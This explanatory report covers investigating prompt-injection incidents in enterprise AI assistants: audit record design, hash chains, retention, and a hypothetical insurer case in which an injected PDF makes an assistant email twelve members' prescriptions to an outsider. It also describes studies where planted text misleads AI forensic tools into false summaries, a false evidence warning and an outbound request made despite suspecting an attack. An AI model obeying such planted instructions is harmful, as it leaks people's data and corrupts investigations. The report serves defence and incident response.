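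A bank that uses a commercial model through a vendor normally cannot access the model's internal activity. Dong and colleagues found a possible way around this by feeding other models' transcripts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its classifier detected the injections about as well as the classifiers built for the original models. A firm might be able to screen its stored transcripts this way, although the researchers tested only transcripts from open models. On two of the models, they also tested attacks that a program had rewritten until they fooled the agent, and attacks with an added instruction meant to suppress the internal signal. The classifiers detected both, but neither kind of attack was optimised directly against the classifiers, so a more targeted attack might do better.

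### Attack, request or product fault

No single test settles the cause, but several together can make one explanation much more likely than the others.

| Evidence | Injection | User's request | Product fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the recipient's address came from | Outside text | The user's own message | Neither, or the wrong record |
| Replay with the suspect passage weakened | The action usually disappears | The action usually remains | The action usually remains |
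| Other sessions | The action recurs where the assistant read the same passage | No particular pattern | The action recurs without the passage, often after an update |

The Copilot fault that exposed labelled emails fits the last column, because it affected many customers whatever their emails contained.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation into a research assistant that had produced a report with false information about one topic. The model might have made it up, a web page might have misled it, or someone might have planted a false document in its knowledge base. The log contained the research plan and the web pages visited, so the analyst could rule out the first two explanations. But it did not record which file the assistant had loaded from the knowledge base, so the analyst knew the type of attack but not which document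 to remove.

The categories sometimes overlap. If an employee tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, and an outsider has added an item, the agent is doing what the employee asked when it completes that item. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their method because the user has let anyone who can edit the file decide what the agent does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that an incident's root cause may combine the text, the model's behaviour, the retrieved material and how a tool ran. EchoLeak, for instance, required both an attacker's email and a flaw in Microsoft's product.

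### What the record should contain

The table below shows one record from an imaginary bank. Priya Shah, who manages corporate accounts, asks an assistant to summarise a client's message and acknowledge it. The assistant also emails the client's balances to a stranger. None of the product logs described earlier contains all the fields in this record.

| Field | Entry in this record | What it helps to establish |
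|---|---|---|
| Sequence and time | Entry 5 of the session, 10:42:07 | The order of events, and whether an entry is missing |
| User | P. Shah, signed in on her office laptop | Whose permissions the assistant used |
| Agent | Correspondence assistant, started by a typed message | Whether a person or a schedule started the work |
| Versions | Exact model and settings; standing instructions, version 18; tool list, version 6 | What a replay needs |
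| User's request | "Summarise Harbour Foods' new message and acknowledge it" | Whether she asked for this email |
| Retrieved passage | Input 3: page 4 of the attached PDF, as the model received it | What the passage told the assistant to do |
| Provenance | Attachment from an outside sender, received 09:58; fingerprint of the original file | Who could have written it, and whether the file has changed |
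| Earlier tool result | Input 4: balances of three Harbour Foods accounts | Where the disclosed figures came from |
| Tool call | Send email, with the full recipient, subject and body | What the assistant tried to send |
| Source of the recipient | Found in input 3; absent from the request and all other inputs | Which text supplied the address |
| Policy decision | Rule 12, version 4: allowed, because the email had no attachment | Whether a control failed or did not apply |
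| Approval | None; rule 12 did not require it | Whether a person saw the email first |
| Destination and result | Mail server accepted the message for the outside address, 10:42:09 | Whether the data left |

The record shows that Shah asked for an acknowledgement and did not supply the stranger's address, which appeared only in the PDF. The policy rule worked as written, so the bank has to change it. Whether the PDF was malicious depends on the wording of the passage, since genuine business letters also contain addresses. If the passage included an instruction to send balances there, the bank has a strong case, and repeated replays could strengthen it.

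Software can fill in the "source of the recipient" field by searching the earlier inputs for the exact address, much as Yun and colleagues did for payment details in their logs. An exact search fails if the model has reworded or encoded the value, so when the search finds nothing, the field should record "no match found" rather than "no source".

The record must contain the retrieved passage as the model received it, since a PDF can look different on screen. The provenance field should also list everyone who could edit the source. For an email, that is the sender, but for a shared spreadsheet it might be two hundred employees and a supplier.

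Developers also have to record tool inputs at the right place in their code. In a case Cai and colleagues describe, one extra line recording the file's location just before the program loaded it would have identified the poisoned document. Without that line, the analyst still had 1,518 places in the code where the bad content might have entered, even after using the log to rule out others. The researchers built a tool, Origin, that correctly narrowed the search to a single place in each of eight test incidents. It works for software that follows a fixed sequence of steps, but they did not design it for agents that choose their next step.

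### How a hash chain reveals changes

A firm that relies on such a record may have to show that nobody edited it afterwards. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

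Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler function to show the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of 0. Suppose five entries record how many client files an assistant opened in five sessions, and someone changes the third from 40 to 1.

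| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 03 | 3 | 03 |
| 2 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | 94 | 1 | 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 60 | 2 | 87 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 10 |

The original hash for entry 3 is 94, the last two digits of 7 × 22 + 40 = 194. After the change, the calculation is 7 × 22 + 1 = 155, which gives 55. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash of 94. If the forger replaces that hash with 55, entry 4 no longer matches its stored hash, and each further replacement causes a mismatch in the next entry, up to the end of the chain.

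But a forger who controls the whole log can replace all three hashes with 55, 87 and 10. The chain is then consistent, so the auditor can detect the forgery only by knowing that the last hash used to be 21. The forger could also delete entries 4 and 5. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological research, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that never had the deleted entries.

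Someone outside the log administrators' control, such as a timestamping service or an outside auditor, therefore has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. The hash contains no readable log data. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log under the firm's own control still requires outsiders to trust the firm. How often to send out the hash depends on how much recent history the firm is willing to lose. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, suggests that a high-risk system might send it after every privileged action, which for a bank could mean every payment or outgoing email.

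### Why an intact chain can still be incomplete or false

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. If the assistant opened a file and the software wrote no entry, the chain holds no record of that action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly does not guarantee a complete log. A chain also doesn't ensure that its entries are true. If faulty software wrongly records that Shah approved the email, the chain will preserve the false entry.

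*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by the software running an agent. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A bank already has some separate records of this kind, such as its mail server's list of every message it sends. The bank can find gaps in the agent's log by checking that list for messages from the assistant that have no matching entry.

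Firms often need to prove that an assistant never broke a rule, for example when a hospital wants to show that forty patients' charts never left its systems. This requires independent records of every route by which the assistant could have broken the rule, whereas a single genuine log entry can prove that it did.

### A second store of secrets

The record in the example contains the client's balances and the text of its message. A year of such records would hold much of the bank's confidential business in one place, and an attacker who stole them would get that information without using prompt injection. Data-protection law also requires the bank to justify keeping the records.

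Copies of prompts do get stolen. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published by the security company Dragos, Moore (2026) put canary tokens in two million AI prompts. These tokens are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. The study found three breaches at providers, stolen prompts, and providers that had ignored settings for zero data retention.

HD Moore's team put each secret, such as a password or an access key to an empty Amazon account, in only one prompt and sent it to only one provider, so any later use identified the company that had leaked it. The study ran from July to November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. In the largest breach, attackers took about 200 Amazon keys in a few short periods in late October. They first used one key the day after Moore planted it and were still using it three weeks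 later. The three breached providers all learned of the breaches from Moore. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to other companies' models, has since removed three providers, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

Faisal reports that one Chinese AI lab opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. This shows that some system extracted the addresses but does not prove that the lab stored the whole prompts. The count of breaches is probably too low, because a thief who reads a prompt without using the fake secret triggers no alert.

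Moore tested companies that run or resell models, and the published accounts do not name Microsoft's or Anthropic's own services among those breached. The study is still relevant to a bank's records because the providers held the same kind of text and did not notice the theft. The bank could use the same method by planting a fake client file among its content records and watching for anyone who tries to use the details.

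### How much text to keep, and for how long

The survey of language-model vulnerabilities recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an incident without retaining unnecessary sensitive content. Injections usually arrive in text written by outsiders, so a firm could save all outside text in full but save only the version number and fingerprint of each internal document. This works if the document system keeps old versions. The firm should also save the full text from internal sources that outsiders or junior staff can write to, such as the public table in the *OMNI-LEAK* experiment, because those sources are riskier.

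The firm can then protect the text it keeps in several ways. A legal hold (an instruction to stop deleting material that a lawsuit or investigation may need) affects each differently.

| Measure | What it protects against | Cost to an investigation | Under a legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Theft of the stored files without the key | Little, unless the firm loses the key | Keep the keys as well as the files |
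| Split access | One curious or dishonest employee | Delay while a second person agrees | Lawyers can freeze records without reading them |
| Redaction | Exposure of the removed details | May remove the injected passage or the stolen data | Stop it for the records concerned |
| Short retention | Theft of old records | Evidence may expire before anyone suspects an attack | Suspend deletion for the records concerned |

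Encryption and split access should come first because they keep the evidence intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and lets the firm disclose one event at a time, so a bank could show a regulator the entry about Harbour Foods without opening other clients' records. Encryption and single-event disclosure don't help much if an attacker takes over an administrator's account with access to both the files and the keys, so different people should control the files and the keys.

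Redaction works best on details that an investigator will never need, such as live passwords. Automatically redacting account numbers is riskier, because an account number may be what the attacker stole or changed. A firm could instead replace each number with its own consistent code and store the key separately. An investigator could then trace the number from a retrieved file to an outgoing email.

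A firm can delete text without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text but keeps the entry and records the erasure in the chain. The firm can still prove that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the passage that led to it. A fingerprint can reveal a short secret, such as an account number, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match. A firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, then erasing that value along with the text.

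The right retention period depends on how long attacks stay hidden. Cato first reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft on July 29, 2026, and the public learned of them 127 days later. A Copilot customer that deleted its logged text after 30 days could not then have checked whether anyone had used the flaws against it in July. For most firms, it seems reasonable to start by keeping the encrypted text for about six months and the log entries without the text for several years, or longer if the law requires it.

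A legal hold should cover specific sessions, people or documents. If a firm responds to one lawsuit by suspending all deletion, it keeps every client's text indefinitely, and the short retention period no longer protects them. The firm also has to act before the next scheduled deletion, so its security staff need the authority to preserve a session's records as soon as they suspect an injection, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether a lawsuit is likely.

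## Responding to a suspected injection

A firm that suspects an injection has to stop the assistant from doing more harm and find out what it has already done. The response follows much the same order as for any intrusion: detect, preserve, contain, scope, decide on notification, remove the source, restore, and test. The steps themselves differ because the attacker never logged in and the assistant acted with permissions the firm had given it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that most security teams have mature plans for ransomware, but very few have one for discovering that someone has been exploiting a live assistant through prompt injection for three weeks.

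### What the published guides recommend

The US standards agency NIST covers cyber incidents of every kind in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61. Two guides deal specifically with AI: the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the non-profit OWASP. In March 2026 Microsoft published a shorter playbook for what it calls prompt abuse.

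| Guide | Evidence | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Preserve the integrity and origin of incident data and of the investigators' own notes | Balance quick recovery against a fuller investigation | Follow set procedures on whom to tell and when |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Make forensic copies before containment | Disable tools, quarantine data sources or reset memory, depending on the system | Names the main laws and advises getting legal help |
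| OWASP | Collect logs from the AI system, connected applications and infrastructure | Start within 15 minutes for a critical incident | Tell executives at once; lawyers assess the firm's duties |
| Microsoft | No separate step | Restrict access with Microsoft's security products | No separate step |

The guides differ most on timing. The Coalition wants copies made first, while OWASP's example target leaves little time to make them. The Coalition's own sample playbook for prompt injection breaks this rule. Its steps after detection are to suspend the session, filter the document or disable the agent, then alert the security team, and finally record the incident.

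Responders can mostly avoid the conflict between containment and preserving evidence by separating containment measures that destroy evidence from those that don't. They can switch off an assistant's ability to send email immediately, because this destroys no evidence. They should copy the assistant's memory and conversation history before resetting the memory or purging the history, both of which the Coalition lists as containment.

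In the worked example in Microsoft's playbook, a finance analyst clicks a link to a news article. Hidden text at the end of the link makes an unapproved AI tool write a misleadingly negative summary. No data leaves the firm, so the example doesn't help a firm that has to count the people affected. The playbook's first step, finding out which AI tools staff use, is still useful because a firm cannot preserve the records of a tool it doesn't know about.

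### Hour 0: detection

A hypothetical US health insurer has an appeals assistant that summarises letters from clinics, looks up members' records and can send email. The assistant runs under a shared service account that can open 48,000 member records, each covering one person.

At 9:05 on a Tuesday, an appeal arrives as a PDF containing hidden instructions. At 9:40 a clerk asks the assistant for a summary. Following the hidden instructions, the assistant also searches 340 records for members who take a certain drug, finds 12, and emails their names, addresses and prescriptions to an outside address. At 10:20 the clerk notices a sent message she did not write and reports it. At this point the insurer does not know how many members' data was exposed.

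In this incident, a genuine account sent a well-formed email, so security software had no malware or login from an unusual country to recognise, as it often does in an ordinary intrusion. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that AI incidents can look like ordinary ones, such as a compromised account, although the trigger and the evidence may be different. A responder who assumes that someone stole a password will reset it and close the case without removing the PDF, which another clerk could then summarise.

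NIST recommends a preliminary review of every report to confirm that an incident has occurred and judge its urgency. For this review, the analyst only needs to check whether the assistant did something the clerk's request does not explain, and can work out later whether an injection, the clerk or a product fault was responsible. Meanwhile, the insurer should assume that its 60 days for notifying members under HIPAA began with the clerk's report.

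### The first hour: preservation

At 10:31 an administrator switches off the assistant's email tool. The team then copies the evidence before changing anything else. Most of it is text in services that keep changing, and some belongs to the vendor, whereas in an ordinary intrusion much of the evidence is on machines the firm can seize or copy.

| Evidence | How the insurer could lose it |
|---|---|
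| Session transcript | It expires, or the clerk deletes the chat |
| The PDF and the email that brought it | A helpful colleague deletes them as dangerous |
| Copies in the search index | The index updates when the original changes |
| The assistant's stored memories | A later conversation overwrites them, or a responder resets them |
| Standing instructions and tool settings | An administrator changes them during containment |
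| Mail, network and record-access logs | New entries replace old ones |
| Logs on the vendor's servers | The vendor deletes them on its own schedule |

A shared document would be even more urgent to copy than an emailed PDF, because the attacker might still be able to edit it.

The team should save the assistant's raw output as well as its inputs, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises, because rerunning the same inputs may not reproduce the output. The team should also hash each file, record who copied it and when, and restrict access to the copies because they contain members' medical details.

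Nobody should question the assistant in the same session, because that could set off the hidden instructions again or change what the assistant has stored in memory.

### Hours 1 to 2: containment

The insurer has to revoke the assistant's ability to act and then remove the injected text from every place the assistant can read. It has no infected computer to disconnect or stolen account to lock, as it would in an ordinary intrusion.

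For the first part, the team revokes the assistant's tool permissions and access tokens, including any it uses to act for the clerk or connect to other services. Microsoft gives the example of revoking an agent's managed identity, the credentials that let it reach other systems without a person signing in. Changing the clerk's password would achieve little, because the assistant's service account has its own credentials. The team also blocks the other ways the assistant could send data out, such as opening web pages and loading images.

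The second part takes longer. Many assistants search an index of short passages cut from documents. Deleting the PDF may leave its passages in the index until the next update, and another assistant may use the same index. The attacker may also have sent the PDF to other mailboxes. The team therefore quarantines the email in every mailbox that received it, blocks the matching passages in the index, and disables any stored memory created since 9:40. Investigators can still read quarantined material, but the assistant cannot.

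Each measure has drawbacks. With its tools off, the assistant can't process appeals, and members are still waiting for decisions. NIST suggests classifying containment measures by how long they can last. Following its examples, the insurer might turn off all the assistant's tools for a few hours, block outside attachments for up to two weeks, and permanently narrow the service account's access.

NIST also describes a tactic in which responders steer an attacker into an isolated environment to watch what they do. It warns that delaying containment can be dangerous and that the team should consult its lawyers first. This tactic is rarely much help with an injection, because the attacker's instructions are already in the PDF and the team can study them on a separate system with invented records.

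### Hours 2 to 30: accessible, retrieved and transmitted

The insurer now has to work out how many people the incident affected. Three counts matter, and people under pressure easily confuse them:

- **Accessible** records are those the assistant had permission to open, here 48,000.
- **Retrieved** records are those whose contents entered its context, here 340.
- **Transmitted** records are those whose contents left the insurer, here 12.

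The team can get the accessible count from the permission settings almost immediately. That count, 48,000, is the only figure it can defend until it has better evidence.

At hour 4, the log of the insurer's record system, which is separate from the assistant's own logs, lists 340 records that the service account opened for this session. The team has to check that the log also covers search results, because a results page can put members' names and diagnoses into the assistant's context even if the assistant opens no records.

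At hour 6, the mail server's copy of the outgoing message shows the names of 12 members. An analyst also reads everything else the assistant sent that morning, because a search for exact matches could miss disguised details.

The insurer still can't be sure that only 12 people's data was leaked. The assistant had a tool for opening web pages, and it could have put more members' details into a web address. The tool ran on the vendor's servers, so the insurer's own network logs don't cover it. The insurer can confirm the count of 12 only at hour 30, when the vendor supplies its log and there are no such requests in it.

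| What the logs cover | Number the insurer can defend | Likely notice under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records, and every outgoing route with its content | 12 | Letters to 12 members; report to HHS after the end of the year |
| Retrieved records, but not every outgoing route | 340 | Letters to 340 members; report to HHS after the end of the year |
| Neither, or only logs with known gaps | 48,000 | Letters to 48,000 members; report to HHS at the same time; media notice in any state where more than 500 of them live |

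The insurer could therefore send 12 letters or 48,000 after the same attack, depending on which logs it kept. Sending all 48,000 to be safe would alarm 47,988 people whose data never left its systems.

If the insurer had complete outgoing records but no log of what the assistant retrieved, it might still be able to defend the figure of 12 people, but it would have to argue that the risk was low for the other 47,988 instead of for 328. An insurer that can improve only one of these logs should probably choose the outgoing one.

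The legal thresholds are based on the number of people affected, and one record can cover several people. If the 340 records were family policies averaging one and a half people each, they would cover 510 people. The insurer would then have to report to HHS at the same time as it wrote to the members, even though there were fewer than 500 records.

The team must also look beyond the clerk's session and search every session, index and memory for the injected passage and its sender. NIST calls estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the response, and warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets.

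### When the investigators' own AI reads the evidence

The transcripts for such a case can run to thousands of pages, so the team may want an AI tool to summarise them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using AI to analyse and summarise evidence, but also warns that attackers can target forensic tools that use AI. The evidence here contains text that has already misled one model and might also mislead the model that summarises it.

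Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured this danger in security logs. An attacker can write to many log fields, for instance by choosing the username in a failed login. The researchers generated 200 log entries for each test condition and, in the 120 that recorded an attack, added text meant to make the attack look harmless. They had GPT-4o mini classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

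Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence, text that imitated the end of the log and then added an official verdict succeeded in 96% of cases. The success rate was 75% when the prompt labelled the fields as untrusted, 27% when a keyword filter also cleaned them, and 38% when the model had labelled fields and could answer only from fixed templates. The misled summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely called it harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

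Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from a security administrator, made the undefended model classify 68% of attacks as benign. Labelling the fields cut this to 15%, but also restricting the model's answers raised it to 33%. Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest one.

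Pandey and Bhujang tested one older model on artificial logs, so these rates do not predict how a current product would perform. They don't report how often the model missed attacks with no added text. But one kind of added text, made to look encoded, had a success rate of zero in every condition, which suggests that the model seldom missed an attack when no text was added.

Filtering the evidence first is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a rule-based filter caught only 3 of 20 injections planted in security logs. The filter was designed to detect structural oddities and known signatures, not to interpret meaning.

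An AI investigator with tools can do more than write a bad summary. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted plain text notes on disk images, the exact copies of a drive that investigators examine. They connected a small Gemma model to Autopsy, a widely used forensic program, and ran three demonstrations:

1. A note claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses. The model, which received files only as text, reported that the case contained no rhinoceros pictures.
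2. A note told the model to record a fault in the evidence. The model found a folder it could write to on the investigator's computer and saved a false warning that the whole disk image was unreliable.
3. A note asked for a web request before the final report. The model considered that the note might be an attack, and made the request anyway. In a real case, that request could tell a suspect that the investigation had begun.

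Each demonstration was run only once. In wider testing, the notes misled larger models less often, and many attempts failed only because the model never opened the note. Giving the model the actual photographs stopped the first attack on one of the two models tested. The researchers did not test their other proposed remedies, which include cutting off network access and giving the tool as few permissions as possible. They also point out that these limits protect the computer but do not prevent an attack from changing the tool's conclusion.

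Human review doesn't solve the problem unless the team reads the PDF's text as the assistant received it.

The insurer's safest approach is to get all three counts from ordinary database queries and exact searches, which cannot follow injected instructions. An AI tool can suggest where to look, provided it runs on read-only copies, has no network access, and cites a log entry for every finding so that a person can check it. Breitinger and colleagues also recommend showing the tool a harmless test instruction before the real evidence. If the tool obeys it, the team should not use that setup. Passing the test doesn't show that the tool would resist a different instruction.

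### What the vendor has to provide

Without the vendor's log, the insurer in this example would have had to use a figure of 340 instead of 12. The Coalition for Secure AI makes AI providers responsible for the robustness of the model and its built-in guardrails, and customers responsible for monitoring and incident detection. That division works badly when only the provider has a record of what data left, so the contract has to give the customer access to that record.

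OWASP advises firms to ask the provider for a detailed report on the cause and the remedy, and to review the contract's terms on breach notice, liability and audit rights. It puts that review after the incident, when the insurer has little bargaining power. NIST recommends writing incident disclosure and information sharing into supplier contracts from the start, and including suppliers in response planning. For an AI assistant, useful terms would require the vendor to:

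- preserve the records of a named session within four hours of a request, at any time of day;
- supply the tool calls, retrieved text and outgoing addresses within 24 hours, in a form the customer can search;
- tell customers about security flaws and logging faults that may have affected them, with dates;
- name a contact who can answer technical questions, and take part in the customer's exercises;
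- keep to these duties for as long as it holds the customer's data, even after the contract ends.

These time limits are suggestions, and a small insurer may not be able to get a large vendor to agree to them. It should at least find out before signing which outgoing requests the vendor logs, because the vendor can't hand over records it never kept. HIPAA's 60-day limit for vendors is far too long for an investigation like this one.

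### Hours 30 to 72: notification and privilege

The insurer has to write to the 12 members, since an unknown outsider has their prescriptions. For the other 328, it has to decide whether it can demonstrate a low probability that anyone compromised their data. It has a good case, because the logs from the record system, mail server and vendor are consistent and come from separate sources. It records its reasoning, the logs it relied on and the period each one covers.

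Other deadlines may come sooner than HIPAA's. Some states require insurers to report certain events to the insurance commissioner within 72 hours, so the insurer may have to file before it finishes investigating. If the vendor had not answered by then, an honest early report would state that 12 people were confirmed as affected, that up to 340 might be, and that the insurer was waiting for one log. This would look much better than reporting a firm figure of 12 and raising it to 340 a week later.

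Lawyers often want to direct the investigation so that legal privilege protects it. In the United States, privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an opponent in a lawsuit may still be able to obtain the transcript, the PDF and the mail log, even if the insurer's lawyers collected them.

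Hiring an investigator through a law firm does not guarantee that the investigator's report can be withheld in a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security company's report on its 2019 data breach. The bank's lawyers had been involved in commissioning the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled against the law firm Clark Hill on similar grounds in 2021.

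A common approach is to keep two sets of documents. The security team writes a factual record of the incident and its response, assuming that regulators and opponents in litigation will read it. The lawyers commission whatever analysis they need to advise on liability, and limit who receives it. The HIPAA risk assessment belongs in the first set, because the insurer has to prove that it was entitled not to notify 328 people, and that is hard to do without disclosing the assessment.

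### Removing the source and restoring the assistant

After an injection, the insurer removes the injected text by deleting the PDF from every mailbox, rebuilding the affected part of the index, and deleting the suspect memories. It keeps sealed copies of all three as evidence. After an ordinary intrusion, a firm instead removes the malware and fixes the flaw that let it in.

It also has to find text the assistant produced under the attacker's influence. The clerk's summary of the appeal may be wrong, and the assistant may have saved part of it to the member's file. OWASP recommends reassessing everything a compromised model produced during the incident. Here that means checking every summary, draft and record entry from sessions in which the assistant read the PDF or anything derived from it.

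Much of OWASP's advice on eradication and recovery doesn't apply to an injection, because it deals with damage to the model itself. Checking the model's files, cleaning its training data and retraining it are sensible if someone has tampered with it. An injection doesn't change the model, so the model remains just as likely to follow the next one.

For a critical incident, OWASP gives example targets of four hours to remove the cause and eight to restore service. The insurer could not have met the first one responsibly, since it was still searching for copies of the PDF. It could restore a limited service sooner by bringing back one ability at a time:

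1. The assistant summarises appeals but cannot look up records or send anything.
2. It can look up the record of the member who made the appeal, and no others.
3. It can draft replies, which a clerk sends.

The insurer may decide never to go further. The limit in the second step would have stopped this attack from reaching the other members.

Before each step, the team tests the assistant on an isolated copy with invented members and the original PDF. One successful block proves little, but if the attack fails in all of 59 independent runs, the team can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below 5%. That result applies only to the wording tested, so the team should also test the permission check directly by requesting another member's record without the model. The permission check doesn't depend on an injection's wording.

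### A rehearsal with pass criteria

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, along with hands-on drills. A tabletop exercise can establish who has the authority to switch off the assistant at night. It won't show whether anyone can retrieve the logs, so at least one exercise a year should use a working copy of the system.

For that exercise, an organiser loads records for 2,000 invented members into an isolated copy of the assistant. She adds a document with a harmless instruction that makes the assistant retrieve some of the records and send a few to a mailbox the insurer controls. She also puts copies of the document in the index and a second mailbox, and plants an entry in the assistant's memory. She seals the true counts in an envelope. Halfway through, she tells the team that one of the outgoing logs is unavailable.

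| Task | Pass |
|---|---|
| Stop outgoing messages | Within 15 minutes of the first report |
| Preserve evidence | Every item in the evidence table copied and fingerprinted within an hour, before anyone resets the memory |
| Find the source | Every planted copy found, including the memory entry |
| Count the records | Accessible, retrieved and transmitted counts all match the envelope, each with a named log behind it |
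| Respond to the missing log | The team raises the number it can defend and says why |
| Use AI on the evidence | The tool ignores a planted test instruction, or the team detects the failure and stops using the tool |
| Get help from the vendor | Records preserved within 4 hours and supplied within 24 |
| Decide on notification | A written decision with reasons within 48 hours |
| Restore the assistant | No unauthorised message in 59 replays, and the system refuses the forbidden request when the team issues it directly |

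The 15-minute limit is OWASP's example for starting to contain a critical incident. The other limits are reasonable starting points that a firm should adjust to its own deadlines and contracts. Each failure needs an owner and a date for fixing it, and the team should repeat the failed part without waiting for the next full exercise. The missing log is likely to cause the most trouble, because a team that has already recorded a small number will be reluctant to replace it with a larger one.
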